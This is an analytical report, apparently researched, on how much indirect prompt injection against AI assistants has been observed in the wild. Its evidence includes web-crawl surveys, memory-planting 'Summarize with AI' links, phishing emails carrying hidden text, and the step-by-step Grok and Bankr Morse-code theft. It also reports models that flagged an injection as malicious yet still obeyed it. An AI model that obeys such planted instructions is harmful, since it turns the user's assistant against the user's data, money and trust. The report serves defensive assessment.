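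Small models reading plain text followed the injected instructions most often, in 8 percent of tests. Closed commercial models such as GPT followed them in 5 of 800 tests and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of the tests. In six tests, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

These rates are for crude instructions, mostly written by website owners. They don't show how a model would respond to someone like Radware's researchers, who kept rewriting their email until ChatGPT followed the instructions in it. The models also had no tools, so the tests measured whether an instruction changed a summary, not whether an assistant would open a mailbox and send out its contents.

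More than half of the planted instructions were in HTTP headers, lines that a server sends with a page but that browsers don't display. An assistant that receives only the page's text would not read them.

### Pranks, promotion and attempted theft

Google published its own survey of Common Crawl in April 2026. The company searched for phrases common in prompt injections, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Some site owners had planted jokes, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others tried to make assistants include useful context in summaries or recommend their business. One site directed AI visitors to a page that never finished loading.

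Google found a few attempts to steal data, including one by a site owner who was plainly experimenting. It did not find significant numbers of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. This is good evidence that attackers had not widely copied those methods onto public web pages, but it does not apply to email.

Google also found 32 percent more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no page counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

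A month earlier, Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, had given a more alarming account based on its own monitoring. Its twelve examples include pages that try to make an AI agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. A scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts, most of them hidden, to make an AI advertising checker approve it.

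Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. That is true of the scam page, whose owner stood to make money and had clearly put work into it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed advertising checker.

Unit 42's percentages also need care. The largest category, at 28.6 percent, was instructions to produce irrelevant output. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2 percent. Unit 42 rates these as critical because it judges severity by intent, but an assistant that only summarises web pages has no database to delete. Google attributed most of the destructive commands it found to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Unit 42 also gives two different figures for attempts to get past content moderation, 9.5 percent in its text and 5.5 percent in its chart.

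Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also reports attempts to commit payment fraud and steal API keys, all found on live sites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cites both Forcepoint's report and Google's as real-world evidence of such attacks. Because Forcepoint selected its ten examples, they show that people have tried these thefts, but not how often.

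### Companies that plant recommendations

The best-documented use of planted instructions is advertising. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a question already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these questions include an instruction, which the visitor is unlikely to notice, to remember the company that runs the site as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations.

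This is parameter-to-prompt injection, the method behind CometJacking and Reprompt. Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Free tools make the buttons easy to add, and the toolmakers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

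These are observed attacks because companies are using the method on people who haven't agreed to it. There is weaker evidence that assistants follow the planted instructions. Microsoft's example is an invented website that ends up in an assistant's saved memories, and it doesn't say how many real users had their assistants' memories changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

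The harm is also uncertain. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation. An assistant told to trust a website might also trust the comments that strangers leave there. If so, an advertiser could unintentionally help a later attacker, but Microsoft reports no test of this.

Its search also doesn't rule out data theft by the same route. It was reporting on links that tried to influence an assistant's memory, and a link like Reprompt's, which asks for private data straight away, needn't mention memory.

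### Phishing emails and a robbed trading bot

The closest thing to an observed attack on email copilots appeared in October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security firm Barracuda analysed a real phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past spam filters. It contained a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a stolen login, along with hidden text that could make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

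Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the report describes no case in which an assistant followed the planted text. As of December 2026, no public account appears to name anyone who lost data because an email copilot or browser assistant followed such text.

Confirmed harm has come from other kinds of AI system. One case is the Cline incident, which probably began with a planted issue title. The clearest theft involved Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by messaging an AI bot in ordinary language on the social network X.

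Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that deals with its bot. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* describes how an attacker emptied much of that wallet in May 2026:

1. A membership token in Grok's wallet gave it the right to make larger transfers. Accounts differ on whether the attacker put the token there or found it.
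2. The attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass the result to Bankr's bot.
3. Grok posted the translation, which was a command to transfer money.
4. Bankr's bot treated Grok's post as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency, worth about $200,000.

The attacker gave Grok its instructions directly, so only the last step resembles an indirect injection. But the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, so the bot certainly carried it out.

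Bankr had previously blocked its bot from acting on Grok's posts to prevent this kind of attack. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that the developers had left the block out of the bot's latest version. They restored it after the theft, and 80 percent of the money came back.

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets, and promised to repay the losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the losses at $170,000 or more. One victim was the entrepreneur Austen Allred, whose wallet lost its Ether, a widely traded cryptocurrency.

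This second case certainly caused harm, but how it happened is unclear. Yu Xian, who founded the security firm SlowMist, blamed another manipulation of Grok and Bankr's bot. However, his post quotes an explanation from the bot's own account, so his claim may not be based on an investigation. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), Allred saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way.

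The Cline and Bankr cases are unusually visible because anyone can download a published program or look up a blockchain transfer. A stolen email leaves no public record, which may partly explain why the confirmed cases don't involve mailboxes.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

When vendors announce a fix, they often say they have no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. They rarely explain whether this means that they searched detailed records and found nothing, that their records wouldn't show an attack, or that no customer has complained.

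To recognise a theft like ReLeak, Microsoft would have to connect an email from outside, a search the employee hadn't asked for and a request to an unfamiliar server, each of which looks normal by itself. This is easier after researchers report an attack, because the vendor then knows which server passed on the data and can search that server's logs, if it has kept them. The search would still miss an attacker who used a different route.

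Customers can see much less. Microsoft's advice on planted recommendations includes searches that a company can run on its own records. These look through emails and Teams messages for AI assistant links containing words such as "remember", and identify employees who clicked them. The results show that a link arrived and that someone opened it, but not whether the assistant followed the instructions in it. To check that, someone would have to read the memories the assistant saved for each employee. The searches also go back no more than 30 days.

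When data leaks through the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak or ReLeak, the customer may have no trace of it. The customer's network logs would show only an employee's ordinary use of the assistant.

Evidence of where an attack began can also be lost. In Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, a report that already contained the copied instructions made Copilot halve the figures in the next report, even though the original hostile file was no longer there. Måløy argues that this makes the manipulation harder to trace, according to The Hacker News. An investigator would find an ordinary internal report and might never learn about the outsider's file. The site also found no public CVE or separate Microsoft advisory for the flaw, so a company might not know to look for it.

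Victims may also blame the wrong cause. If a thief used a stolen login code to get into someone's account, the victim would probably assume they had fallen for a phishing email.

Even so, silence is evidence against widespread theft. Suppose that each company that loses data this way has a 1 percent chance of discovering the cause and making it public. The figure is invented, but the pattern would be similar with others:

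| Companies robbed | Chance that none goes public |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90 percent |
| 100 | 37 percent |
| 500 | 0.7 percent |

The calculation assumes that each discovery is independent of the others. If every theft used the same invisible route, all 500 companies might miss it, and the lack of reports would be weaker evidence. But security firms have been looking for the first confirmed victim of a zero-click attack on Copilot, and announcing one would bring them a lot of attention. Criminals were therefore probably not stealing from mailboxes this way on a large scale by the end of 2026. The lack of reports is very weak evidence, though, against spying by someone who attacks a few chosen companies and never sells the stolen data.

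### Is ordinary phishing still cheaper?

Criminals may not have needed these attacks. A fake login page can work on anyone with an email address, whichever assistant they use. An injection has to suit a particular product and get past its classifier, and it often works only if the victim asks a suitable question. The vendor can then stop it for every customer at once by changing its servers.

Google explains the low sophistication it found similarly. Attackers weigh the effort an attack takes against its benefits, and they had seen indirect injection as exotic and difficult. Even when they took control of an AI system, it often could not carry out harmful actions reliably.

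Criminals can also exploit interest in AI by fooling people, without attacking any assistant. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a fake trading program that installs malware called Needle Stealer. The malware replaces the cryptocurrency wallets in the victim's browser with copies that send the passwords to the attackers.

Google expects the balance to change soon, because assistants can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers can use AI agents to automate their own work. Cato's researchers had agents find the ReLeak flaws, which supports the point about automation. Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven possible stages, such as getting in, persisting and spreading. They argue that the danger is more than theoretical because attacks have grown from three stages to five in three years. They count at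 least 21 cases with four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. Many of their cases come from researchers, though, so the trend is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do.

A technique can spread quickly once someone packages it, as has happened in advertising. A company can install a plugin to plant recommendations in an assistant's memory without understanding prompt injection. A similar kit for stealing email would be harder to maintain because vendors keep closing the routes by which data gets out, whereas the advertising plugin relies on assistants remembering users' preferences, which they are meant to do.

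The emails Barracuda analysed combined phishing with injection. Adding a hidden paragraph to a phishing email takes almost no effort, and the attachment can still fool the recipient if the assistant ignores the paragraph. If the assistant obeys it, the recipient gets a summary from a trusted assistant that describes the email as urgent. Blocking images and unknown servers wouldn't prevent this, just as it wouldn't prevent the false security warning in Gmail. Criminals may well adopt this use of injection first, because it makes the phishing they already do more convincing.
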